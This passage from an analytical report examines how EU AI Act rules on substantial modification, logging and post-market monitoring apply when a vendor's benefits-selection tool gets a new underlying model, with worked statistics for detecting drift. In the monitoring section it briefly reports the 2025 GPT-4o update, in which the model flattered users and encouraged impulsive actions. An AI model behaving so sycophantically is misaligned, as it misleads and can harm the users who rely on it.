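Now suppose that the assessment did not mention new models. The update came after release and nobody planned it, so everything depends on compliance. Three results are possible with the same rise from 200 to 260 selected files:

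- Staff find errors in 78 of the 260 files. That is 30%, as before, and the additional checks fall evenly on all groups. Compliance is probably unaffected, so the update is not substantial even though it was unplanned.
- Staff find errors in 62 files, or 24%. If the instructions declare 30%, the tool no longer reaches its declared accuracy, and the update is very likely substantial.
- Staff find errors in 78 files, but 40 of the 60 additional applicants are clients of the charity for disabled people. Overall accuracy has held, but the tool may be discriminating, which the requirements on risk management and data are meant to prevent. The vendor should treat the update as substantial.

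It may take months to learn which result is correct, because officials first have to finish their checks. The Act has no provisional status for this period. If the update proves to be substantial, the agency has been using an unassessed system since the update took effect. A vendor that can still restore the old model should do so while it tests the new one. Article 26(5) sets a separate test for whether the agency must stop using the tool.

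### When someone else makes the change

Under Article 25(1), a deployer or another third party can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not develop. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the routes: putting one's own name on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. The table applies them to the benefits agency.

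| What the agency does | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the tool | Yes, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Changes the selection threshold within the range the vendor tested | No |
| Changes it beyond that range | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| Connects a different model | Yes, if this affects compliance and the vendor did not plan for it |
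| Uses the tool on existing claimants, although the vendor assessed it only for new applications | Probably |
| Uses a general office assistant to choose applicants for checks | Yes |

Data Protection Report says substantial modification is generally impossible for off-the-shelf tools with a specific function. That is true if the vendor has locked the tool, but the recruitment example shows how much a customer can change using ordinary settings.

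Once the agency becomes the provider of that specific system, the vendor stops being its provider and the agency takes over the vendor's duties, including the conformity assessment. These duties are a large burden for a small authority, and an official could trigger them by moving a slider too far. The vendor may not hear of the change, because Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act to tell the original provider about a modification. It might continue to compare the authority's figures with those of its other customers, as if they all used the same tool.

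An office assistant can also become a high-risk system gradually. Schnurr describes human resources staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare the candidates' skills and experience. In the benefits agency, officials might first ask an assistant to summarise long applications and later ask it which ones look suspicious. The agency would then have an AI system for flagging suspicious applications, though nobody had decided to introduce one. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on such cases. Until it is issued, an agency can reduce the risk with a written rule on what staff may ask the assistant to do.

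An agency that trains the underlying model further is unlikely to also become the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines set thresholds for the computing power used in the modification. For a model outside the most powerful class, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations and reports that few modifications should reach it. If the agency trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 24,000 old applications of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The agency could still become the provider of the benefits tool, because that depends on how the training affects compliance, not on how much computing power it uses.

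When the upstream supplier replaces its model, it makes more sense to say that the vendor changed the system, by letting the new model into the benefits tool, than that the supplier did. Article 25(1) could also be read to make the supplier the provider, since it is a third party that may have substantially modified the tool. But that reading would release the vendor from the provider's duties, even though the vendor chose to build the tool on a component that another company can replace. It would also make the supplier responsible for a product it may never have heard of.

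### Older systems and "significant changes in their designs"

A tool that was on the market before 2 December 2027 has no conformity assessment under the Act to compare a change against, so Article 111(2) uses different wording. Such a tool comes under the Act before August 2030 only if it undergoes "significant changes" in its design from December 2027 onwards.

Recital 177 of the original Act treats this test as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. Recital 39 of the Omnibus does not repeat that. It first states that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", and then that a "significant change" ends it. Under the first phrase alone, correcting a label on a screen would end the exemption. But the article itself requires a significant change, and a recital cannot override it.

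It is debatable whether a new model changes the tool's design. The model does most of the selecting, but the vendor can argue that only this part has been replaced with a newer version and that the tool's purpose, its screens and the vendor's own code are the same. Since the two tests are meant to be equivalent, the answer should depend on the update's effects. A new version is not a significant change if it selects almost the same people in a replay test, but it probably is if it drops 20 of the 100 people the old model selected and adds 50 others.

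Planning an update in advance may not help the vendor of an older tool, because the tool has no first assessment in which the update could have been included. The vendor could cite its own earlier documents, but Article 111(2) does not give them any weight. The same update could therefore end an older tool's exemption even though a newer tool's assessment would remain valid.

Suppose the vendor first sold the tool in January 2027 and the supplier replaces the model in March 2028. If the change is significant, Article 111(2) requires the vendor to comply fully at once, 29 months before the August 2030 deadline, regardless of who made the change. The article also covers deployers, so the agency's duties under Article 26 would start on the same day, possibly without its knowledge. An agency with an older tool should require the vendor to tell it about every new model and explain in writing whether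 the exemption still applies.

Changes made before 2 December 2027 do not count against the exemption. A vendor could therefore move to the newest available model in November 2027 and keep it unchanged for as long as possible. That would preserve the exemption but discourage the vendor from fixing weaknesses that need a new model.

In the exemption, "type and model" refers to a product model, as with cars, not an AI model. If the vendor sells the tool to a new agency in 2029 under the old name but with a significantly different AI model, the name alone will not preserve the exemption.

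### A philosopher's test of identity

Ferrario, a researcher at the University of Zurich, argues that the Act constantly requires judgements about whether a system is still the same, and that a theory of identity can make those judgements clearer. The first conformity assessment describes the system, monitoring checks whether that description still fits, and after a substantial modification the system legally counts as new.

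Ferrario adapts to AI a theory that the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas developed for manufactured objects in general, which identifies an object by its function and context of use. His version has three elements. The *techno-function* is what the system is designed to do. The *trustworthiness profile* is the set of requirements it must meet in its context, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The *trustworthiness level* is a combined measure of how well it meets them at a given time. A system remains the same between two dates only if all three are the same on both.

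The theory suggests that the hospital triage system did not remain the same system after its provider retrained it during an outbreak. New fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation changed its profile, and the provider had apparently not planned for them. Ferrario also refers to a fall in accuracy, although he describes accuracy as stable when he presents the case. The conclusion does not depend on that fall, because a changed profile is enough to make the system a different one.

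As a legal test, the theory is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. It counts a system as the same only if its trustworthiness level is equal on both dates, so even an improvement would create a new system. Regulators could allow a tolerance, but they would then have to choose its size, which is the same problem as setting limits in a change plan.

A combined measure can also hide a serious change. Suppose the benefits tool scores 0.80 for accuracy and 0.90 for fairness, and the level is their average, 0.85. After the update, it scores 0.86 for accuracy and 0.84 for fairness. The average is still 0.85, so under the theory the tool is still the same system, even though disabled applicants now face more checks. The definition in Article 3(23) handles this better because it lets an authority examine each requirement separately.

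The theory is more useful for comparing two systems at one point in time. Ferrario finds no test for this in the Act. In his example, authorities want to buy two face-recognition systems from one vendor for two airports. Both rely on the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities consider them the same system, but the vendor disagrees. On his account, the answer depends on whether the profile includes speed as a requirement.

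The vendor of the benefits tool faces a similar problem if it introduces the new model at six agencies and leaves the old one at the other six. All twelve have bought the same product, but test results from the first six are weak evidence of how the tool performs at the others. Monitoring reports should therefore state the model version and settings for each agency.

Ferrario offers the theory as a way of thinking, not a tested procedure. His two recommendations do not depend on it. Providers should describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test, and they should report trustworthiness in a standard form that allows comparison over time and between users. If the vendor writes only that the tool "supports the processing of applications", almost no change will alter its purpose. Specifying that the tool selects new housing-benefit applications whose documents contradict each other lets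 an official tell when someone uses it for something else.

### Guidance still to come

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it planned for 2026. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published even a draft. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government page, also lists guidance on updates and modifications to systems already on the market, which could clarify the test for older tools.

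The Commission can borrow from guidance in other fields. Schnurr points to the guidance on software changes in medical devices, which combines examples of significant and minor changes with a flowchart. He also cites draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The test there is whether an update brings new or greater risks that the first risk assessment did not anticipate. The Commission has announced practical guidance on that law in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The method in the Cyber Resilience Act guidance would suit AI systems, but its examples concern cyberattacks and would not help a vendor judge when a rise in benefit checks matters.

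Schnurr wants routine updates to remain outside the definition, so that companies do not delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. That fear seems exaggerated for the benefits tool, because the vendor does its own assessment and would only have to repeat the tests that the change affects. It is more justified for medical devices, where an outside body may have to take part in the assessment.

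He also suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has together become substantial. If five updates each raise the share of selected applications by 0.6 percentage points, the share goes from 10% to 13% without a large jump at any step. A vendor that compares each version only with the one before may never notice the increase. Because the definition refers to the first conformity assessment, the vendor should keep the results from that assessment and compare every new model with them.

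## What the logs record, who holds them and for how long

To compare a new model with the old one, the vendor has to know when the model changed and what the tool did with each application before and after the change. The logs are often the only record of this. Article 12 requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer.

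### Three purposes and one fixed list

For most systems, Article 12 sets out what the logs are for and leaves the choice of events to the provider. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the system must be able to record events relevant for:

- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk or to a substantial modification;
- supporting the provider's post-market monitoring;
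- supporting the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

A new model in the benefits tool matters for all three, so the vendor can hardly justify a log that omits the change. But Article 12 requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the Act never defines traceability, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out. One vendor might record every application the tool reads, while another might record only crashes and restarts. The second log would probably fall short, because an agency can't monitor the tool's selections from a list of crashes.

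Article 12 requires that the system be able to keep logs, but it does not expressly oblige anyone to switch logging on. Where relevant, however, the instructions for use must describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs, and the agency must follow those instructions.

Remote biometric identification is the one use with a fixed minimum list. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on recorded footage with a police database. Their logs must be able to show:

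- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data for which the search found a match;
- the people who verified the result.

The last item reflects Article 14(5), which in most cases forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If police stop the wrong person, these records show which image led to the match and who confirmed it. They are much less useful for finding people the system missed, because the list covers only input that produced a match. The list also omits the recognition software's version, so if matches rose from 20 to 30 a week after an update, the minimum log would not show that the software had changed.

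Police may also have to delete some of this data early. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26(10), if a court or authority refuses permission for a search of recorded footage, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They must still document the use of the system in the police file.

### Who controls the logs

The provider and the deployer must each keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act does not define control. If the benefits tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor clearly controls the logs. If it runs on the agency's own servers, the agency does, and the vendor may have none. Control is harder to determine when the tool runs on the vendor's servers but the agency can download the logs from a web page. The agency arguably controls the logs it can download, but each party may assume that the other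 is keeping them.

An agency can also lose logs when it changes vendors. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for an agency must delete or return the data when the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep them. Article 19 of the AI Act does require the vendor to keep logs, but only for a limited period. An agency that may need the logs later should have them transferred before it closes its account.

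The Act does not require the upstream supplier to keep its records, even though they might be the only proof of which model answered a particular request. The vendor can ask for these records in the written agreement under Article 25(4).

### Six months, ten years and an appeal

Both the vendor and the agency must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. A vendor may well treat that minimum as the default. The Act does not specify when the period begins, but the natural reading is that it begins when the system creates each entry.

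Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system came onto the market. An authority could still ask in 2037 how the vendor designed and tested a tool first sold in 2028. But the documentation describes the tool in general, so anyone who wants to see what it did with one person's application needs the logs.

Time limits for challenging a benefits decision are usually short by comparison, but they start only when the agency announces its decision, which may be months after the tool has selected the application. In Germany, the Social Courts Act gives people one month to object to most decisions on social benefits, or a year if the letter did not properly explain how to object. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act gives people six weeks to object and another six weeks to appeal to a court.

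Suppose a German agency's tool gets a new model on 14 March 2029. On 20 March, the tool selects for checks an application from a client of the charity that helps disabled people. The checks last until 12 July, when the agency refuses the claim. The applicant objects on 8 August. On 20 September, the vendor and the agency both delete the log entry, six months after the tool created it. The agency rejects the objection on 25 October, the applicant goes to court in November, and the court hears the case in 2030. By then, nobody can tell from the logs which model selected the application.

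The loss may not affect the claim itself, since the court can decide from the documents whether the applicant qualifies. It matters if the applicant argues that the tool singled out disabled people and so delayed their payments. Saving this one entry when the objection arrived would not have been enough, because the applicant also needs other people's entries to show that the tool treated similar applications differently, and most of those people never objected.

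The wording "appropriate to the intended purpose" supports keeping the logs for longer. The benefits tool helps an authority take decisions that people can challenge, so the logs should be kept at least until the time for a challenge has run out. If the German agency's letter of 12 July had misstated the right to object, the applicant could have objected until July 2030, almost 16 months after the selection. Keeping the logs for two years would cover that case and leave some time to deal with the objection. The agency should also suspend the deletion of logs for that case and comparable ones as soon as anyone complains about the tool.

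### What the Act does not expressly require

Outside biometrics, Article 12 does not specify what a log entry must contain. For the benefits tool, the most important omission is the model version. There is a good argument that the vendor must record it anyway, because one purpose of the logs is to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification, and replacing the model is an obvious candidate. A separate list of update dates would serve the same purpose if every application moved to the new model at the same moment, but not if the vendor first tried the new model on a random tenth of requests.

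Researchers and security specialists already recommend recording a system's version, though their recommendations are not binding. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a checklist for testing compliance, includes version records that let an assessor reproduce earlier states of a system. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, recommends logging the model version, its filters and policy settings, and who changed the model and when.

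The Act does not expressly require the logs to include the full input either. The same application can be run through another model only if the full input was logged or the agency still has the original in its case file. The Act also does not mention the threshold for selection or the official's later decision.

An entry can also contain the right data and still be of little use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI agents, argues that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but fail to support human oversight if nobody can interpret how its items relate. An entry reading "48213, 0.71, 09:12" would record an event, but an official could not tell whether 0.71 is high, what the tool compared it with or whether it led to a check. The paper therefore treats Article 14, on human oversight, as a stronger basis than Article 12 for demanding meaningful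 records. The argument fits the benefits agency, whose officials must be able to detect anomalies and interpret the tool's results.

### An entry that dates the change

The following entry would be enough for the agency to date the change in March 2029. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | What it helps the agency establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the result | 14 March 2029, 09:12:40 | When the tool assessed the application |
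| Application code | A-7F31 | Which case it was, using a key that only the agency holds |
| Tool version | 4.2, as before | Whether the vendor changed its own code or instructions |
| Model version reported by the supplier | 2029-02; until the day before, 2028-06 | Whether the supplier replaced the model |
| Filters and settings | F-18, S-3 | Whether something else changed under the same model version |
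| Supplier's request number | 90-551-27 | Which of the supplier's own records to ask for |
| Fingerprint of the input | 9c41…e07b | Whether the application on file is the one the tool read |
| Score and threshold | 0.71; selected from 0.65 | How close the case was |
| Result and reason | Selected; documents contradict each other | What the official saw |
| Official's decision, added later | No error found, 2 April | Whether the check was worthwhile |

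The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code.

In March the agency receives 2,000 applications, about 840 of them before the switch to a new model. The old model selects 84 of those (10%), and the new one selects 151 of the remaining 1,160 (13%). The monthly total is 235, or just under 12%, so the vendor's alert for shares above 12% is not triggered. Sorting the entries by model version shows both the jump and the day it began. Judging whether the jump could be due to chance requires a separate statistical test.

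The tool has to log every application, including those it does not select. Otherwise the agency knows how many people each model selected but not how many it assessed, and cannot calculate the share selected. The vendor should also request a dated model version from the supplier. If it requests "latest" and records only that word, the log will look the same before and after the model changes.

At one kilobyte each, a year's 24,000 entries take up only 24 megabytes. Storing a five-megabyte scan of every application as well would add 120 gigabytes, which is still affordable but creates a much larger data protection problem.

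### The conflict with data minimisation

Benefit applications record the applicant's income, family circumstances and often medical details. The GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs (data minimisation) and to keep them in identifiable form only as long as it needs them (storage limitation). A log containing a second copy of every application would give attackers and curious staff another way to get at these data.

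Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the six-month minimum for keeping logs applies "unless provided otherwise" in other laws, particularly data protection law. Read literally, this is circular, because the GDPR in turn permits processing that another law requires and limits the right to erasure in such cases. The six-month minimum probably still applies, because the GDPR sets no shorter fixed period for these logs. Data protection law then mainly limits how much each entry contains and how long anyone may keep it after six months.

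A log can be useful without containing the application, and this is the best reply to the minimisation objection. The entry above has a code instead of a name and a fingerprint instead of the text. The application stays in the agency's case file, under the rules that already apply there. After the deadline for appeals, the agency can delete the application code, the request number, the fingerprint and the exact time, and keep the date, versions, score and result for comparisons over longer periods.

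A coded entry is still personal data as long as the agency holds the key, and in a small town an unusual case may be recognisable without the key. To rerun an old application, the vendor needs the agency's help and the original file. If the agency deletes its case files after a year, the fingerprints in the logs can no longer be matched to them, so the agency and the vendor have to coordinate their retention periods. The agency should also record why it chose its period, because a data protection authority will not accept possible future usefulness as a reason.

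Logs also affect officials. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping can help people challenge a system but can also have harmful effects. If each entry names the official who overruled the tool, a manager can rank the five officials by how often they do so, and the officials may start to agree with the tool more often. The agency can reduce this risk by restricting access to the names and banning their use in staff appraisals.

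### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into technical requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general, which CEN and CENELEC also plan to adopt as a European standard. EN 18229-1 is a separate European standard that builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and links it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have been published.

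The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which iTeh reproduces in part, makes risk the main criterion for choosing what to log. An entry can consist of a time, a source, an event type, the data and a severity level. Normal operation, automated monitoring or human intervention can each trigger an entry, and the examples of automated monitoring include checks for unwanted bias and model drift. The provider must justify its choice of events in the technical documentation. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

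*EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the draft's clauses on log content and storage. Most of the required content concerns errors, including codes, severity, failed operations and attempts to recover, but logs must also include times and component identifiers. Replacing a model produces no error if the new one runs smoothly, so to log the change, the vendor will have to treat the model as a component and record its version. The draft reserves long retention for logs that the law requires.

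The European draft is closer to the needs of the benefits agency. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, dated May 2026, has separate clauses on events that indicate a substantial modification and on events that help deployers monitor a system. It also defines traceability, which Article 12 does not. Under this definition, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was working, well enough to verify that it was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market", which is hard to do without recording the version. The definition omits the deployer and the person affected, though both may need the same reconstruction.

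The draft also requires longer retention where an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm. Logs must then last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A vendor of a housing-benefit tool should plan for this longer period, because a tenant could lose their home while waiting for a wrongly delayed benefit, and a late payment from the agency would not undo that loss.

CEN plans to publish the European logging standard on 30 May 2027. The quality management standard EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. If the logging standard moves at the same pace, vendors could rely on it from about the beginning of September 2027, three months before the duties start.

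CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster procedure that skips the final vote if the consultation is positive and leaves the comments for the next edition. If CEN and CENELEC use it here, the first edition of the standard may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. An agency that buys a tool in the meantime can attach its own list of log fields and retention periods to the contract.

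## Can monitoring detect that outputs have changed?

With a dated log, the agency can compare 200 selections in one month with 260 in the next and quickly calculate whether chance could explain the rise. Finding out whether the model or the applicants changed takes longer, and finding out whether the new selections are worse takes longest.

### Changes that suppliers did not catch

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It had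 not announced the change because it expected the effects to be subtle.

In August 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened the answers of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers from 5 August. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the cause.

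The benefits agency would hardly notice a fault of this size. If 0.8% of its 2,000 monthly applications went to the wrong servers, 16 applications would be affected. Even if the tool selected all 16, the monthly total of selected applications would rise by only about 14, because the tool would have selected about two of them anyway. The total normally varies by roughly that much by chance. The log would probably show the same model version throughout, because the fault was in the servers.

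Anthropic had similar trouble in March and April 2026, this time in products built on its models, including the programming assistant Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the trouble to a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. A vendor that builds on a finished assistant therefore has more changes to watch for than one that uses the model directly.

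Suppliers choose which failures to publish, so these accounts are poor evidence of how often models change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which companies sell access to a model, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Their method sends the letter "x" and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. At one OpenAI model's prices, this would cost 14 cents a year. But it works only where the supplier discloses the probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the endpoints they could reach did so.

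*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses inputs for which two answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it gives. The vendor of the benefits tool could do something similar with applications that score just above or below the selection threshold. Either method can prompt a closer look, but neither measures how a change affects applicants.

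Specifying a fixed model version in the contract reduces the risk but does not remove it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o that gave opposite results in May and June 2026. The researchers infer that OpenAI silently updated the model. This is a single case with eight runs in each month, and a server fault like Anthropic's might have had the same effect.

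### What happens when a version changes

Controlled comparisons give the same tasks to two versions of a model. In the one closest to a public decision, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average grade shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, by between 19 and 133 points. The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, with the newer model grading the same essays 133 points lower. A school that made this switch between two year groups would see grades fall sharply even if the students wrote equally well. An update to one of Amazon's models raised grades by 125 points, so a vendor can't assume that newer models are stricter.

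A stable average can also hide many individual changes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran each of 900 tasks 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the instruction-following tasks, the average success rate rose by 1.9 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 8.3% of these tasks and reliably better on 11.3%. They chose tests on which the models still made many mistakes, so these shares may be lower in ordinary use.

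### Could chance explain the rise?

The usual test for two monthly shares divides the difference between them by the size of difference that chance alone typically produces:

z = (0.13 − 0.10) / √(0.115 × 0.885 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 3.0

Over both months, 0.115 is the share selected (460 of 4,000) and 0.885 is the share not selected. If nothing had changed, a z of 3.0 or more in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand. Statisticians commonly treat a z beyond 1.96 in either direction, which would occur 5% of the time if nothing had changed, as a real difference.

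Before relying on this test, the agency should know how many cases it needs. For each period, the number is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The middle term measures how much the two shares vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the rise, so a rise half as large needs about four times as many cases. With 2,000 applications a month, the agency gets just enough cases in one month. A town with 200 a month would need almost nine months of data from before the change and the same amount from after it.

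An agency with a year of stable figures can use them as the earlier period. It then needs only about 1,000 new cases, or two weeks of applications, for the comparison.

Small groups are much harder to monitor. Suppose 100 of the monthly applicants are disabled and the share selected among them rises from 10% to 16%. By the same formula, the agency would need about 490 cases per period, so it would take nearly five months to detect a rise twice as large as the one among all applicants. If the vendor combined the figures of twelve such agencies, it would reach that number in under two weeks. But combining them would not help if the problem came from one charity's standard sentences in one town.

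Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the agency tests ten separate groups every month, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will cross the 5% threshold without any real change. The formulas also assume that applications are independent, which they are not if 50 tenants of one landlord apply after the same rent increase. An alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to test further than as proof that the model has changed.

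### The replay test

Suppose the vendor replays 500 stored applications through both versions of the tool. The old model selects 50 of them and the new one selects 80. Forty applications become selected, 10 cease to be, and the other 450 have the same result as before. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 50 that changed:

z = (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2

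If the new model were no more likely to select people than the old one, the 50 changes should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. The numerator is the actual imbalance, and the denominator is the imbalance that chance typically produces. If the vendor had compared two separate groups of 500 applicants, with 50 selected in one and 80 in the other, z would have been only 2.8. Testing both models on the same applications removes the differences between applicants, which account for much of the chance variation.

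McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between changes in each direction. If 40 applications were newly selected and 40 others were no longer selected, z would be zero, although the tool would treat 80 people differently. So the vendor should also report the share of cases with a different result, here 50 of 500, or 10%. *RADE* (2026), a framework for operating language models safely, uses this share as its measure of drift. It treats changes as a way to find cases that someone should inspect, not as failures in themselves.

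Some of the 50 changes may be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same application. The vendor can measure this noise by running the old version twice. If 12 of the 500 results differ between those runs, a similar number of differences between the old and new versions may also be noise. A single run of each version can still show that the overall share has risen, but it does not reliably show which applications changed. In Xu and Wu's comparisons, tasks became reliably worse in 202 cases, but single runs showed a right answer turning into a wrong one in only 87 of them. The vendor should run the changed applications several more times before anyone draws conclusions about particular applicants.

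Comparing scores as well as selections makes the test more sensitive, because a score contains more information than a yes-or-no result. That is why the vendor needs hundreds of applications to compare selections. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 fixed essays would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, while detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100.

The choice of stored cases also matters, as an early dispute about ChatGPT showed. The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported a steep fall in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers between March and June 2023. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime. In their own test, the March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it was not,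 so neither could really do the task. Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that were not prime and still measured a fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%.

A replay set of only applications the old model had selected would have the same flaw, because it would reveal the 10 that drop out but none of the 40 that come in. The set should include many unselected applications, some borderline ones and any that have caused trouble. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping such a set unchanged and rerunning it whenever the supplier, the model version or the instructions to the model change.

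### A new model or new applicants?

A replay test isolates the model's effect because the applications stay the same. To find the applicants' effect, the vendor also runs the new month's applications through the old model. Suppose the switch came at the end of February:

| Share selected | February's applications | March's applications |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 12% |
| New model | 11% | 13% |

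The agency sees only the rise from 10% to 13%. Two of the three percentage points come from the applicants, perhaps because a new form confused them, and one comes from the model. The two effects will not always simply add up, because a new model may perform especially badly on the new form. The vendor can fill in the whole table only while the supplier keeps the old model available. Otherwise it has to estimate what the old model would have done in March.

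A fixed set of cases also becomes outdated. If all 500 stored applications predate the new form, the replay test can't show how the new model handles that form. *RADE* therefore recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

Even the full table does not explain why the old model selects more of March's applications. More of them may contain errors, in which case a higher share is right, or the new form may only make correct applications look suspicious. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that a visible shift in the inputs does not by itself identify what has changed. To decide between the two explanations, the agency needs the *ground truth*, here whether each application actually contained an error.

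### Different or worse?

Sometimes a new model's answers differ only in form. Xu and Wu found that instruction-following scores fell by 3.9 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when they ignored small formatting differences. Formatting can still matter to applicants. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found versions of Claude that returned empty data or added unrequested text. If the benefits tool sends an application to an official whenever it can't read the model's answer, a formatting fault alone could raise the share of applications selected, though the vendor can find and fix such a fault in a day.

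Staff can judge the selections only once the applications have been checked. They have already checked the 10 applications that drop out in the replay test. If three contained errors, the new model would have missed them. Checking the 40 new ones takes 120 hours. Staff should check these mixed with applications that neither model selected, without knowing which are which, because otherwise they may check the new model's selections more closely.

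Results from live use arrive late, and one month of them may be too few to show whether accuracy has fallen. If the share of selected files with errors falls from 30% (60 of 200) to 24% (62 of 260), a test comparing the two shares gives a z of only 1.5, so chance could easily explain the fall. To detect such a fall with 80% power, the agency needs about 860 completed checks per period. At 260 a month, that takes more than three months, plus the time staff need to finish the last checks. The agency can therefore know after one month that the tool selects more people, but still not know in the summer whether it selects them less accurately.

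Errors that the tool misses are even harder to count. The monitoring plan relies on a random check of 50 unselected files a month. If 10% of those files contain errors, the agency could detect a doubling to 20% after about four months. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 files per period, or nearly two years of checks. Twelve agencies could check that many files in two months if they combined their results, so the vendor has a good reason to collect them.

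Some methods can raise an alarm without ground truth. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one that generates many slightly different variants of a model's final layer and measures how often their predictions differ from the model's own. If they differ much more often on new cases than on familiar ones, the model is probably unreliable on the new cases. The method is meant to ignore harmless changes in the population. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which vendors that rent a model over the internet do not have. It is also designed to detect problems caused by changes in the cases, not by replacement of the model.

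Even with complete ground truth, someone would still have to decide what counts as worse. Suppose staff find errors in 72 of the 260 files instead of 62. The new model then finds 12 more errors than the old one but sends 48 more people through checks that find nothing. An agency that mainly wants to recover money may call that an improvement, but an applicant waiting for rent money would not. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that any measurement of accuracy involves such judgements. Someone has to choose the measures, weigh them against each other, select the test data and set the threshold. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify these choices, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standards to leave most of them to providers. The vendor and the agency should agree on them before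 an update, because afterwards each will be tempted to choose the measure that suits it.

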